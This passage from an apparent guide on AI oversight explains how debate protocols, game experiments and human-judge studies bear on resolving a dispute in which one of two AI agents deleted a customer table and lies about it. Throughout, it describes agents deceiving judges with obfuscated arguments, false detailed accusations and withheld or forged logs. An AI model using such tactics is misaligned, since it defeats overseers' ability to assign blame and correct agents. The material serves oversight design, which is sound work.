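| 2 | Payment, −25 | 115 | Yes |
| 3 | Invoice, +60 | 185 | No, it should be 175 |
| 4 | Payment, −10 | 175 | Yes |

The second agent runs the same calculation, gets 165, and says step 3 is wrong. The judge adds 60 to 115 and rejects the first agent's answer. If the second agent had named step 4 instead, it would have lost, because 185 − 10 is 175. The judge would need only one check even if the calculation had a million steps.

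With this protocol, the honest side always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, because more computing can't make a wrong step correct. A related protocol repeatedly halves the calculation, much like refereed delegation.

Real arguments also contain steps that depend on human judgement, and people disagree. In an example about whether caffeine helps students learn, one debater leaves out a study because of a flaw in its methods, and estimates that three in four people would agree about the flaw. If the other debater disputes this estimate, the judge asks a sample of people and compares their answers with it. In this version, the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, provided that small changes in such estimates don't affect the final answer too much. Taking the majority result of repeated debates raises that figure.

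These guarantees require a complete argument in steps that a person could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if the judge is consistently wrong about some kinds of step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a checkable argument may also be far too long for an AI system to write, even when the system's own calculation is short. The debaters then have to break the question into parts and examine only some of them, as in the original proposal.

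### When neither side can find the flaw

*Debate update* describes a serious weakness in this approach that Barnes and Christiano found when they tested debate with people. A dishonest debater could often build what they call an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that neither side can locate.

Their simplest example is a very large number made by multiplying two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. The dishonest debater says that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it, and is therefore prime. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which one to dispute.

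The honest debater can only say that there must be an error somewhere. A liar can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct, and the judge may be unable to tell the two cases apart. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps that must all be true, and the judge checks 20 at random. If one step is false, the judge has a 2% chance of finding it. Finding no error is therefore 98% as likely with a flawed argument as with a sound one, so it barely changes the odds that the argument is flawed.

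Barnes and Christiano also describe how to construct such an argument. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It argues for that claim, then repeats the procedure many times. By the end, it is either defending something true or has made enough false claims to support a false answer easily.

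Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) point out in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that a dishonest debater can force a draw by using an obfuscated argument. A draw would be a good result for a guilty agent in a mutual accusation, because the judge would be no more likely to blame it than to blame the honest agent.

### Estimating instead of locating

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) gave the second debater an easier task in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One debater, the prover, splits its argument into claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it considers too high or too low, and says which. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach a claim the judge can decide. The prover earns points during the debate only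 by correctly identifying errors in the estimates.

The prover can no longer win merely because nobody can find the flaw. Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true claim, whose estimate is only ten percentage points too low, so it gains little. If the prover hides its error the same way one level further down, the estimate will be off by about one percentage point.

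An honest prover needs an argument that small errors won't overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this stability and measure it with a number ρ. If each claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. A conclusion that depends on 100 claims all being true has a ρ of 100, because a 1% risk of error in each claim could add up to certain failure.

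The protocol guarantees that an honest prover can win if it can answer every claim in its argument and the argument is stable. An honest estimator can win on average with computing power comparable to the prover's, even against an obfuscated or unstable argument. However, a true but unstable argument loses, because the protocol cannot distinguish it from a false one. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem.

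Two weaknesses remain. The guarantee against a dishonest prover holds only on average over many questions, and the estimator has to adapt its strategy to the particular prover it faces.

### Honesty as the best strategy

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both weaknesses for the same class of stable arguments. In its protocol, the second debater, here called the challenger, can show that the prover's argument depends too heavily on a few claims, in which case the prover loses immediately. Otherwise, the challenger picks one claim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues with that claim.

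Suppose a conclusion is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and the prover says that 66 do. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the prover's 66 claims are false. A challenger who checks one of the 66 at random has at least a 26% chance of finding a false claim. If the prover says that only 50 papers support the conclusion, one false claim is enough to overturn the conclusion, and a random check might find that claim only 2% of the time. The challenger can then object that the argument is too fragile.

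Li and colleagues extend this to other ways of combining claims. The challenger gives each claim *i* a nonnegative weight *t*ᵢ, choosing the weights with the smallest sum such that any set of errors that could change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. That sum is ρ, the same measure of stability as before. The challenger picks claim *i* with probability *t*ᵢ/ρ, so if the errors could change the conclusion, it picks one with probability at least 1/ρ. For the 66 papers, each weight is 1/17 and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9.

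If the protocol allows a maximum ρ and the argument has *d* levels, a wrong answer loses with a probability of at least

ρ⁻ᵈ

in each run. With a limit of 4 and three levels, this is 1 in 64. The judge would need 293 runs to catch a wrong answer with a probability of 99%. If each claim rested on 99 others, an exhaustive check would cover 970,299 facts.

Under this protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other does. The guarantee holds for each question separately. The challenger doesn't have to know which claims are false, but the honest prover must be able to answer every claim in its argument and find a version of the argument that stays within the limit. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that can use human judgement only by asking questions can do substantially better, so fragile arguments still take a lot of human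 judgement to check.

### Knowing an answer and knowing what another agent did

All these protocols give both debaters the same question and access to the same facts, though one debater may be able to calculate more than the other. But in a mutual accusation, the guilty agent knows what it did, while the innocent agent may know only that it is innocent. If nobody else had access to the database, the innocent agent can conclude that the other one is guilty, but it cannot work out by reasoning alone which command deleted the table.

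Suppose the clean-up agent describes 600 commands it ran that morning and says none of them harmed the customer table. The billing agent knows that at least one description is false but not which one, much like a debater facing an obfuscated argument. The billing agent can search for the false description if a log contains the commands, but more computing power won't help if the only source is the clean-up agent's memory.

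Prover-estimator debate does not close this gap. In the proof, the estimator keeps up with the prover by repeatedly consulting the prover's strategy. This reasonably describes a contest of skill between two copies of one model, since they have the same abilities, but the billing agent cannot consult the clean-up agent's memory of the incident.

The guilty agent can also make the more convincing accusation. It can describe the real deletion, with the right time and command, and change only the name of the agent. An innocent accuser has no such details, so a judge who took detail as a sign of honesty would blame the wrong agent. But because the false claim is about its own conduct, the innocent agent knows which claim to dispute, unless compaction has removed its memory of what it did.

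So it makes sense for each agent to defend an account of its own work while the other challenges that account. An innocent agent can answer questions about what it did, and with Li and colleagues' protocol it could challenge the guilty agent's account without knowing where the lie is. If an agent has lost too much memory to take part, the overseer could pick the claims for it. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies related protocols that need one prover and no opponent.

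But a denial is a fragile argument. "None of my 600 commands deleted the table" is false if even one of them did, so ρ is 600. If the protocol limited ρ to 4, an innocent agent would lose even though its denial was true. If there were no limit, checking one command at random would find a single deletion among the 600 only 0.17% of the time. When the commands are in a log, the overseer should have a program check all 600. Barnes and Christiano note that if the judge can check every step, there is no need for a complicated debate.

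The overseer can also reduce the difference between what the two agents know. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activity, which would make deliberate lies easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute. After questioning the agents separately, the overseer could similarly give both of them read access to all the logs and to each other's saved context window. The innocent agent could then search these records for the deletion.

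### What the judge can check

Anyone can calculate whether 91 is prime at any time, but a judge cannot check a claim about a past act by calculation. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin flip, where two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether it was heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin.

A judge can settle a dispute by checking a reliable record instead of a calculation. In the theory of doubly-efficient debate, the judge may consult human judgement and outside sources such as sensors or search results. A log entry can be such a source if neither agent could have changed it and the system that wrote it recorded what happened accurately. Whether debate can help therefore depends on the dispute coming down to something the judge can check, such as a calculation or a reliable record.

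| Last point in dispute | What the judge can check |
|---|---|
| Would this script delete the customer table? | The judge can run it on a copy of the database. |
| Did the overseer approve the deletion? | The judge can look for a signed permission in a complete log. |
| Which machine sent command 4,012? | The judge can look up the connection in the server's log. |
| Which agent sent it, if both ran on that machine and nobody recorded their processes? | Nothing |
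| Did the billing agent request the deletion over a channel that nobody logged? | Nothing |

If the judge has nothing to check, debate can only identify the point on which it is one agent's word against the other's. Suppose debate always leads to the decisive point, and a reliable record of it exists in 60% of disputes. A judge who guesses in the other 40% will be right 80% of the time, and every wrong verdict will come from a dispute without a record.

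The judge must also read the record correctly. Since the judge checks only one point, a mistake there can decide the whole dispute, and a dishonest debater can partly control which point that is. If the clean-up agent knows that the judge confuses time zones, it can build its story around a timestamp from a server in another country. Irving and colleagues worry that human judges may also favour what they already believe. They suggest using several judges and asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. The debate is not working if every new statement still changes the judge's mind near the end.

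The two agents may not be true opponents. If the overseer drops every case without a clear culprit, both agents gain from confusing the judge. Both also gain if they can blame a third agent. Buhl and colleagues warn that models might withhold good counterarguments they don't want people to know about. An overseer can at least avoid rewarding confusion, for instance by keeping both agents paused until the dispute is settled.

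Both accusations may also be false, as when a faulty script deleted the table. In Irving and colleagues' version of debate, neither debater has to defend a false position, because both may give the same answer. The judge should also reward a debater that admits it doesn't know and can show why the question is too hard to answer. An overseer should therefore let each agent argue that neither of them did it, or that there isn't enough evidence in the records to tell. Otherwise, an honest agent would have to make an accusation it cannot support.

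Finally, the theorems show that an honest debater has a winning strategy, but they don't show that a given agent will find it. Irving and colleagues expected debaters to learn good strategies by playing against copies of themselves. The billing agent may never have practised debate. If the clean-up agent runs a much stronger model, it may also be able to tell lies that the billing agent cannot refute.

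### Disputes that still meet the assumptions

The honest side keeps most of its theoretical advantage when every claim in the dispute cites a protected log entry, signed message or file version. The overseer can enforce this by having the judge ignore any claim without such a citation. Both agents must be able to read all the records, which must be complete for the relevant period. An agent that disputes a claim has to say what is wrong with it, and the judge then looks up the cited record.

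In the dispute over connection 17, these rules make up for what the billing agent did not see. It can find command 4,012 in the log and trace it to the clean-up agent's machine, so it does not need to remember the deletion. The judge does not have to judge which agent seems more honest. This kind of dispute resembles the written-out calculation, with log entries as its steps.

Even then, a correct verdict may leave the overseer with a misleading picture. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can often win with any of several sets of true statements, and can choose among them to influence the judge about something else. In their model of doubly-efficient debate, a debater could slant its estimates slightly and still win, and the information it conveyed this way could grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Similarly, the billing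 agent might prove that it did not delete the table by citing only entries that also make the clean-up agent's earlier work look careless. An overseer who uses the debate to decide how far to trust either agent in future should therefore look at the entries that neither side cited.

### When an agent withholds evidence

If another company runs the clean-up agent, the overseer may be unable to get its log. The judge can still learn something from a refusal to produce it. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) studies a similar situation, in which a salesman can withhold information about a product. In equilibrium, buyers expect any information he withholds to be unfavourable.

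Suppose a company wants its agent to look as innocent as possible, and can show or withhold the agent's signed log but cannot alter it. The log contains 0, 1, 2 or 3 suspicious commands, all equally likely.

1. If companies never showed their logs, the judge would expect an average of 1.5 suspicious commands. A company whose log contains 0 or 1 does better by showing it.
2. The judge now knows that a withheld log contains 2 or 3, or 2.5 on average. A company whose log contains 2 therefore shows it too.
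3. Only a company whose log contains 3 has no reason to show it, so the judge can infer what a withheld log contains.

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. Competition may be unnecessary if the judge reasons strategically, knows which facts to ask about and knows what each party wants, because the judge can then interpret one party's silence. If the judge is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough, though strongly opposed interests can help make up for the judge's limitations. For example, the billing agent has good reason to tell the judge that the clean-up agent's company should have a log for noon.

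This inference fails when the judge cannot tell whether the company has the evidence. Suppose an innocent agent's company always produces the log if it still exists, and a guilty agent's company never does. If 5% of logs go missing for harmless reasons, a missing log has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.05, or 20, against the clean-up agent. Starting from even odds, this raises the probability of its guilt to 95%. If half of all logs go missing, the ratio is only 2 and the probability is 67%. The overseer should therefore find out before the debate which records each side must keep and for how long. If the log's entries are numbered, the judge can also see when a company has withheld only the incriminating one.

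The evidence must also be impossible to forge, or a guilty agent could show a false log instead of withholding the real one. And the company must have no other reason to stay silent. An agent may have a duty of secrecy, as with the billing agent's confidential settlement, or the log may contain customers' personal data.

When disclosure has such drawbacks for the parties, a judge can end up worse off hearing from two of them than from one. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that this can happen because each party may reveal less when it expects the other to reveal more. If each company waits for the other to open its logs, the judge may see neither set. An overseer can reduce the drawbacks by letting an outside inspector read both logs and report only the entries that concern the customer table.

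## How often the honest side loses

In debate theory, an honest agent has a winning strategy when the dispute depends on something the judge can check. Experiments show how often the honest side loses when the judge can't check anything, or could but doesn't.

### A detective, a culprit and a voter

In the experiment closest to a mutual accusation, *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025), language models played Mini-Mafia, a four-player version of the party game Mafia. One player is the culprit, one is the detective and two are ordinary villagers, and the roles are secret. The culprit kills one villager, and the detective learns who the culprit is. The three survivors then send two short public messages each, in random order, and vote in secret on whom to arrest.

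The detective and the culprit normally vote against each other, so the surviving villager decides. The villager knows that one of the other two is the culprit but has only their messages to go on. A judge without logs would be in the same position if the billing agent had seen the clean-up agent delete the customer table.

Over 14,000 games, the culprit escaped arrest 35.4% of the time. Winning and losing culprits alike almost always answered the detective's accusation by accusing the detective, but the winners did it more skillfully.

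The 35.4% includes games in which the detective never made an accusation. Llama 3.1 8B kept its role secret in 69.9% of its games as detective, and the culprit won 72–83% of the time when it played against five different models. GPT-5 Mini nearly always revealed what it knew in its first message, but still lost 26% of 500 games against the same five models. Its losses ranged from 5%, when Grok 3 Mini played both culprit and voter, to 41%, when Mistral 7B did.

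The strength of the culprit's case doesn't easily explain some of these losses. In one game the detective named the culprit at once. Claude Sonnet 4, as the voter, wrote that it was leaning towards believing the detective, then voted to arrest the detective. In another game the culprit claimed to be the real detective and said it had investigated the voter and found it innocent. The voter knew it was innocent and took the statement as proof that the culprit was honest. A guilty clean-up agent could use the same trick by telling the judge true things that have no bearing on who deleted the table.

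The voters still did better than chance, though they would have had only even odds if each side had simply accused the other without giving details. This may be partly because the game's rules give the detective something specific to say from the start, and the culprit has to react to it. In a real dispute, the guilty agent can accuse first and include details of the deletion that the innocent agent doesn't have.

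### What decides the vote

Costa and Vicente predict the culprit's chance of winning, *p*, with the formula

logit(*p*) = *v* × (*m* − *d*),

where logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). The number *m* measures how well the culprit's model deceives, *d* how well the detective's model gets its information across, and *v* how strongly the voter's model responds to the difference between them.

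Suppose the detective is more convincing than the culprit, with *m* − *d* = −1 and *v* = 2. The logit is then −2, so the odds are e⁻², or 0.135, and *p* is 0.135/1.135, or 12%. The table gives the culprit's chance for three voters, and also for a culprit who is more convincing than the detective.

| Voter's sensitivity (*v*) | Detective more convincing (*m* − *d* = −1) | Culprit more convincing (*m* − *d* = +1) |
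|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 27% | 73% |
| 2 | 12% | 88% |

A voter with *v* = 0 is guessing. Greater sensitivity helps only when the detective is more convincing than the culprit, and when the culprit is more convincing, it makes the voter wrong more often than a coin toss would be. So if the clean-up agent runs a much more persuasive model than the billing agent, a more attentive judge could be more likely to reach a wrongful verdict, unless the judge has evidence besides the two agents' words.

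The formula needs only 30 numbers for ten models. Costa and Vicente fitted it to four fifths of the combinations of models and used it to predict the rest. Its average squared error was 0.0073, compared with 0.0312 for always predicting 50%. It was least accurate where it gave the culprit a high chance of winning.

Grok 3 Mini voted correctly 85.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 only 50.6%, which is no better than guessing and worse than several much smaller models. But this ranking of voters is a poor basis for choosing a judge. The newest models in the experiment date from August 2025, and later ones are probably better at both voting and lying. Rankings also depended on the instructions. When Costa and Vicente cut these to a dozen words, the new ranking of culprits correlated only moderately with the old one (0.5).

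Two studies of larger games suggest that honest players can attract suspicion by holding back. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) used a version of Werewolf in which an honest player called the Seer secretly learns other players' roles. On average, the others rated the Seer 55.1% suspicious and the werewolves 53.3%. Suspicion of the Seer fell from 57.2% before it revealed its findings to 48.5% afterwards. The small gap between the Seer and the werewolves deserves little weight, because the paper gives the number of statements as 7,320 in one place and 324 in another.

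The culprit isn't obvious from reading the transcript afterwards either. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) gave GPT-4 Turbo transcripts of Mafia games with two culprits each. It named at least one culprit in 52% of cases when GPT-4o agents had played, compared with 38% expected from guessing, and in 59% when people had played, compared with 40%. The models are old, the study covers only 63 games, and the agents wrote far longer messages than the people, so the comparison between agents and people is weak.

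### Why it pays to accuse

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, measured how single accusations changed a model's view of the players, which votes alone don't show. They collected 1,224 messages from games of Werewolf in which one player suspected or accused another. An observing model, always on the villagers' side, rated both players from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a werewolf) before reading the message. Afterwards it stated how far its view of each had moved, on a scale of the same length. The researchers repeated this with 40 configurations of open-weight models.

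A direct accusation from an honest villager raised suspicion of the accused by 0.98 points on average. A false one from a werewolf raised it by 0.74, about three quarters as much. Accusing someone also lowered suspicion of the accuser, by 0.51 points for honest villagers and 0.34 for werewolves.

Prior trust mattered more than truth. The table shows how far suspicion of the accused moved, counting both hints and direct accusations.

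| Observer's earlier view of the accuser | Honest accuser | Werewolf as accuser |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | +0.94 | +0.96 |
| Neutral | +0.71 | +0.53 |
| Distrusted | +0.33 | +0.14 |

The largest models, with 30 billion parameters or more, resisted accusers they already distrusted, whether the accuser was a werewolf or honest. When the accuser was a werewolf, the models' suspicion of the accused fell by 0.12 and their suspicion of the accuser rose by 0.47. When the accuser was honest, their suspicion of the accused rose by only 0.10, and their suspicion of the accuser rose by 0.39.

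This is a serious danger for whichever agent speaks second in a mutual accusation. Suppose the clean-up agent accuses the billing agent first, and the judge comes to distrust the billing agent. When the billing agent truthfully accuses the clean-up agent, the judge may give that accusation less weight and even hold it against the billing agent. Yang and colleagues did not report counter-accusations separately, so the size of this effect is unknown. Their models could also see their own earlier ratings, which may have influenced the answers, and the study includes no closed models such as Claude or GPT. Still, an overseer loses nothing by keeping the first accusation from the judge until both agents have answered.

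### When people judge two accusations

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, Brown University, 2026) tested whether human judges could tell a true accusation from a false one. Each debate was about one of four detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent character whom earlier readers had suspected most. Both debaters knew the whole story and were told not to invent facts. The 369 judges, who had not read the story, each read one six-speech debate and earned a bonus if they named the real culprit.

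In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style. That side repeated an early claim to fix it in the judge's mind, used faulty logic, wrote in jargon, or made longer arguments. The researchers gave this style to the true side in some debates and to the false side in others, to separate the effect of the style from the effect of being right.

The manipulative style moved judgements towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points (margin of error 2.9 to 14.2). In an evenly balanced case, a side could raise its chance of winning from 50% to nearly 59% without adding evidence. Estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 points for faulty logic to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant by itself. The researchers kept only debates in which the style had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so a randomly chosen manipulative speech might have a smaller effect.

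Only 30% of judges correctly identified the side that was using the style. Those judges chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges.

The judges were right in 63% of cases when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. If the two groups were about the same size, the honest side lost about 48% of cases overall, so the judges were barely more accurate than a coin toss.

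Among the 242 judges who explained their decision, those who cited physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other things, such as motive or opportunity. This is a good reason to test telling judges to look for physical evidence, but it doesn't prove that doing so would help. The judges who cited physical evidence may have been more careful readers, or may have read debates with clearer evidence.

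Good writing isn't a reliable sign of sincerity either. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, had four models argue both for and against positions they had consistently chosen beforehand. All four were more persuasive when they argued for their own position, which fits the idea that lying is harder. But when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments, it rated those that went against the debater's own position as clearer and more relevant. A judge who scores the two agents on the quality of their statements could therefore reward the liar.

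### Judges who start out wrong

An overseer's judge may also begin with an opinion, for example that the clean-up agent is the careless one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied judges who started with false beliefs in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true and a false statement on little-known scientific and technical subjects. The two copies wrote their arguments for each round at the same time, and the experiment used both orders of presentation. The researchers chose 507 human judges so that about half began with a false belief about the subject.

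Debate raised the share of people who picked the true statement from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single adviser argued for one side and answered questions, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

Results for model judges varied. GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, but Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. An overseer can't count on such high starting scores, because these models probably knew the facts from their training, which wouldn't cover who deleted a particular company's customer table.

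When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4, as the judge, to take a false view of the subject, it chose the true statement in 13% of cases before the debate and 8% after, even though its instructions allowed it to change its mind if the debate gave it good reason. An overseer should leave any theory about the culprit out of the judge's instructions, because the debate may not correct a false one.

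### Panels of judges

Several judges can do better than one, but only under some conditions. When Carro and colleagues combined the human judges' opinions by majority vote, accuracy after the debate was 62.5%. It was 65.3% when more confident judges had more weight. Letting people discuss the case before giving their final answers didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

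People's more confident judgements were more often correct. After a debate, 61% of all judgements were correct, compared with 75% of those made with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 28% of judgements were that confident.

Using panels of models helped little. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven did not significantly improve accuracy under any voting rule. Making three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 agree on an answer lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. The drop came from panels in which the researchers had given two of the three judges a correct belief. In these panels, most judges were right in 93% of cases before the discussion, but the panel gave the right answer in 82% after it.

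In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority also gave up correct answers more often (16.5% of the time) than wrong ones (8.6%). In panels of different models, they gave up correct answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. The judges in these mixed panels also played people of different backgrounds, so the benefit may not come only from mixing models.

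An overseer who wants several opinions should therefore ask different models and count their votes without making them agree.

### Judges that can check

In the experiments so far, judges could do little more than weigh what the agents said. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its solution. A critic, running the same model, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. It could see both the problem and the solution, which gave it everything it needed to find the answer. Elasky and colleagues recount that in 2024 experiments, debate helped judges who could not see the decisive evidence but did little for judges who could.

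In three of the five pairings of models, the critic cut the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, compared with hearing only the solver's defence. The judge rejected correct solutions about as often with or without the critic. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference.

The successful pairings differed from the others in that their critics were better at recognising wrong solutions than the judge was alone, and their judges checked what the critic said. One of the judges that didn't benefit was gpt-oss-20B. A review of its correct verdicts found that it had checked the solution itself 82% of the time when it heard only the solver. When it also heard the critic, this fell to 31%, and it summarised the disagreement instead of looking for the answer.

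The same could happen with the customer table. A judge with only the clean-up agent's account might look up connection 17 in the database log, but a judge with two lively accounts might just compare them and never open the log. The overseer should read the judge's explanation and reject any verdict that doesn't say which log entries the judge looked up.

Adding rebuttals to the opening statements didn't help. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals, the successful pairings reached the same verdict in 94–99% of cases.

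### The rates side by side

| Task | Judge | What the judge could check | How often the truth lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-Mafia, Costa and Vicente | Ten models | Nothing | 35% of games (votes were wrong 14–49% of the time, depending on the voter) |
| Detective stories, true side first, Liu and colleagues | People | Nothing outside the debate | 37% |
| Detective stories, true side second, same study | People | Nothing outside the debate | 59% |
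| Scientific claims, Carro and colleagues, 2026 | One person | Own knowledge | 42% |
| Scientific claims, same study | Several people, votes weighted by confidence | Own knowledge | 35% |
| Scientific claims, same study | GPT-5.2 | Knowledge from training | 10% |
| Scientific claims, same study | Claude Sonnet 4 | Knowledge from training | 21% |
| Programming and logic, Elasky and colleagues | Weaker models | The whole problem and solution | Accepted wrong solutions 7–10 points less often with a critic, in three of five pairings |

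None of these studies measured real disputes between deployed agents with logs to check. No agent in them had done real damage over hours of work, lost its memory of the damage when its context was compacted, or tampered with a record. In the game and in both sets of debates with a known answer, exactly one side was right, but in a real dispute an overseer would first have to establish whether that is the case.

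The rates therefore don't predict the outcome of any particular dispute well, but they clearly show that it is risky to decide one by argument alone. When the judge had only the two sides' words to rely on, the honest side usually lost between a quarter and a half of the time. The verdict of a judge who is right in 65% of cases, as in Mini-Mafia, has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.9. Better access to evidence should reduce the error rate, but these experiments don't show by how much.

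### Speaking first and speaking last

Order affected the result in three of the experiments, but not in the same direction. In Mini-Mafia, speaking last was an advantage. The detective's side won 72% of games when the detective spoke last and 59% when the culprit did.

Debates that Carro and colleagues ran in 2025 gave a similar result. When debaters took turns, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, favoured the second speaker in all but one of the match-ups between models. The second speaker could answer the first within the same round and also spoke last, so nobody could dispute its final statement. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment shows a bias but not how many errors it caused.

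The Brown study found the opposite. People chose the first speaker 63% of the time when that speaker was right and 59% when the speaker was wrong, even though the second speaker had the last word. But Liu and colleagues kept the order fixed within each of their four stories. The true side went first in two stories and second in the other two, so the result may have come from the stories rather than the order. If the false accusation was more plausible in the two stories where it went first, the figures would look the same.

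The difference may also lie in the judges, since speaking last helped with model judges and speaking first helped with human ones. The evidence is too limited to tell, because the human result rests on four stories and the model result on older models. An overseer can't correct for order with a fixed adjustment, because even the direction of the bias may depend on the judge.

The overseer can instead have the judge decide the case twice, with the statements in opposite orders, and accept the verdict only if both readings agree. At the Mini-Mafia rates of 72% and 59%, if the errors in the two readings were independent, both readings would be right in 42% of disputes (0.72 × 0.59) and both wrong in 11% (0.28 × 0.41). Of the accepted verdicts, 21% would blame the honest agent, compared with about 35% from a single reading. The other 46% of disputes would end without a verdict. In practice, the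 same judge will often make the same mistake twice, so the improvement would be smaller.

### How to conduct a hearing

These results suggest some rules for a hearing between the billing agent and the clean-up agent.

1. **Simultaneous statements.** Both agents write an account of the incident without seeing the other's. The overseer then exchanges the accounts, and each agent writes one reply, again without seeing the other's reply.
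2. **Both orders.** Two fresh copies of the judge read the statements, one starting with the billing agent's and the other with the clean-up agent's.
3. **Hidden names.** The judge sees "Agent A" and "Agent B", and the overseer swaps the labels between copies of the judge. Nothing in the file mentions either agent's reputation or says which one accused the other first.
4. **Equal length.** Both agents get the same word limit. Log entries they attach don't count towards it.
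5. **A cited record for each claim.** The judge ignores any claim that cites no record, as in the dispute over connection 17. A program fetches each cited record and places it next to the claim.

Some of these measures rest on better evidence than others.

| Measure | What the experiments tested |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous statements | Partly tested. Taking turns favoured the second speaker with one model judge, but the experiment could not show whether simultaneous statements make verdicts more accurate. |
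| Both orders | Researchers used this to balance out bias. They did not measure how many wrongful verdicts it prevents. |
| Hidden names | Not tested as a remedy. In Mini-Mafia, players called Bob won 2.2 percentage points more often than players called Diana. |
| Equal length | Not tested as a remedy. Longer arguments gained an estimated 11.1 points with human judges, but the margin of error includes zero. |
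| A cited record for each claim | Not tested as a rule. People who cited physical evidence were right more often, and critics helped only judges that checked. |
| Only one reply each | Tested on programming and logic problems, where leaving out rebuttals altogether made no measurable difference. |

The untested measures are easy to adopt, so an overseer has little reason to wait for proof that they work. The rule about records is probably the most valuable, because it is the only one that gives the judge evidence besides the agents' words. The others can only stop irrelevant things from influencing the judge. They would not have saved the detective in Mini-Mafia who made a clear accusation but had no evidence for it.

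Removing the agents' names doesn't always hide their identities, because an agent that writes "I was sending invoices at noon" has revealed which one it is. The overseer can replace such phrases with neutral ones, but an agent's job may matter to the case, for instance if only one of the two had permission to delete tables. The judge should then see the permission but not the agent's name.

The rule about records can also harm an honest agent. The billing agent may have little to cite if compaction has removed its memory of the morning and its harness kept poor logs, while the clean-up agent can attach dozens of genuine but irrelevant entries. The judge should therefore not decide by the number of citations.

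Elasky and colleagues recommend finding out in advance whether the critic spots errors better than the judge and whether the judge will check what the critic says. An overseer can do this by staging disputes on a copy of the database, with the billing agent guilty in half and the clean-up agent in the other half. The guilty agents should sometimes cite a real log entry that doesn't support their claim, to test whether the judge reads it. If the judge blames the honest agent in 10 of 40 staged disputes, its true error rate in such disputes is probably between 14% and 40%, so a rehearsal of this size can show that a judge is bad but is too small to show that one is good.

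## Reaching a verdict and acting on it

The result of a hearing is one more piece of evidence, which the overseer has to combine with the records, the witness reports and the agents' answers before deciding what to do. The calculations below do this for the customer table. All the figures for the case are invented because nobody has measured them for real agents, but an overseer could estimate similar ones from staged disputes and test copies.

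### Combining the evidence

Suppose the overseer has established that exactly one of the two agents deleted the table and is lying about it, and considers both equally likely to be guilty. Three pieces of evidence then point to the clean-up agent. A network record shows that it connected to the database just before the table disappeared. The agent leaves out this connection when the overseer asks an open question about its morning without mentioning the record. A witness agent also says that the clean-up agent did it.

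All of this could happen even if the clean-up agent were innocent. It often has ordinary work in the database, it may forget to mention a connection, and the witness may be wrong. The overseer therefore needs to know how probable each piece of evidence would be if the agent were guilty and if it were innocent.

| Evidence | If the clean-up agent is guilty | If the billing agent is guilty | Likelihood ratio |
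|---|---|---|---|
| Network record | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Connection left out | 0.5 | 0.125 | 4 |
| Witness report | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 |

If the three are independent, their ratios multiply to 3 × 4 × 2 = 24. The even odds become 24 to 1, so the probability that the clean-up agent is guilty is 24/25, or 96%.

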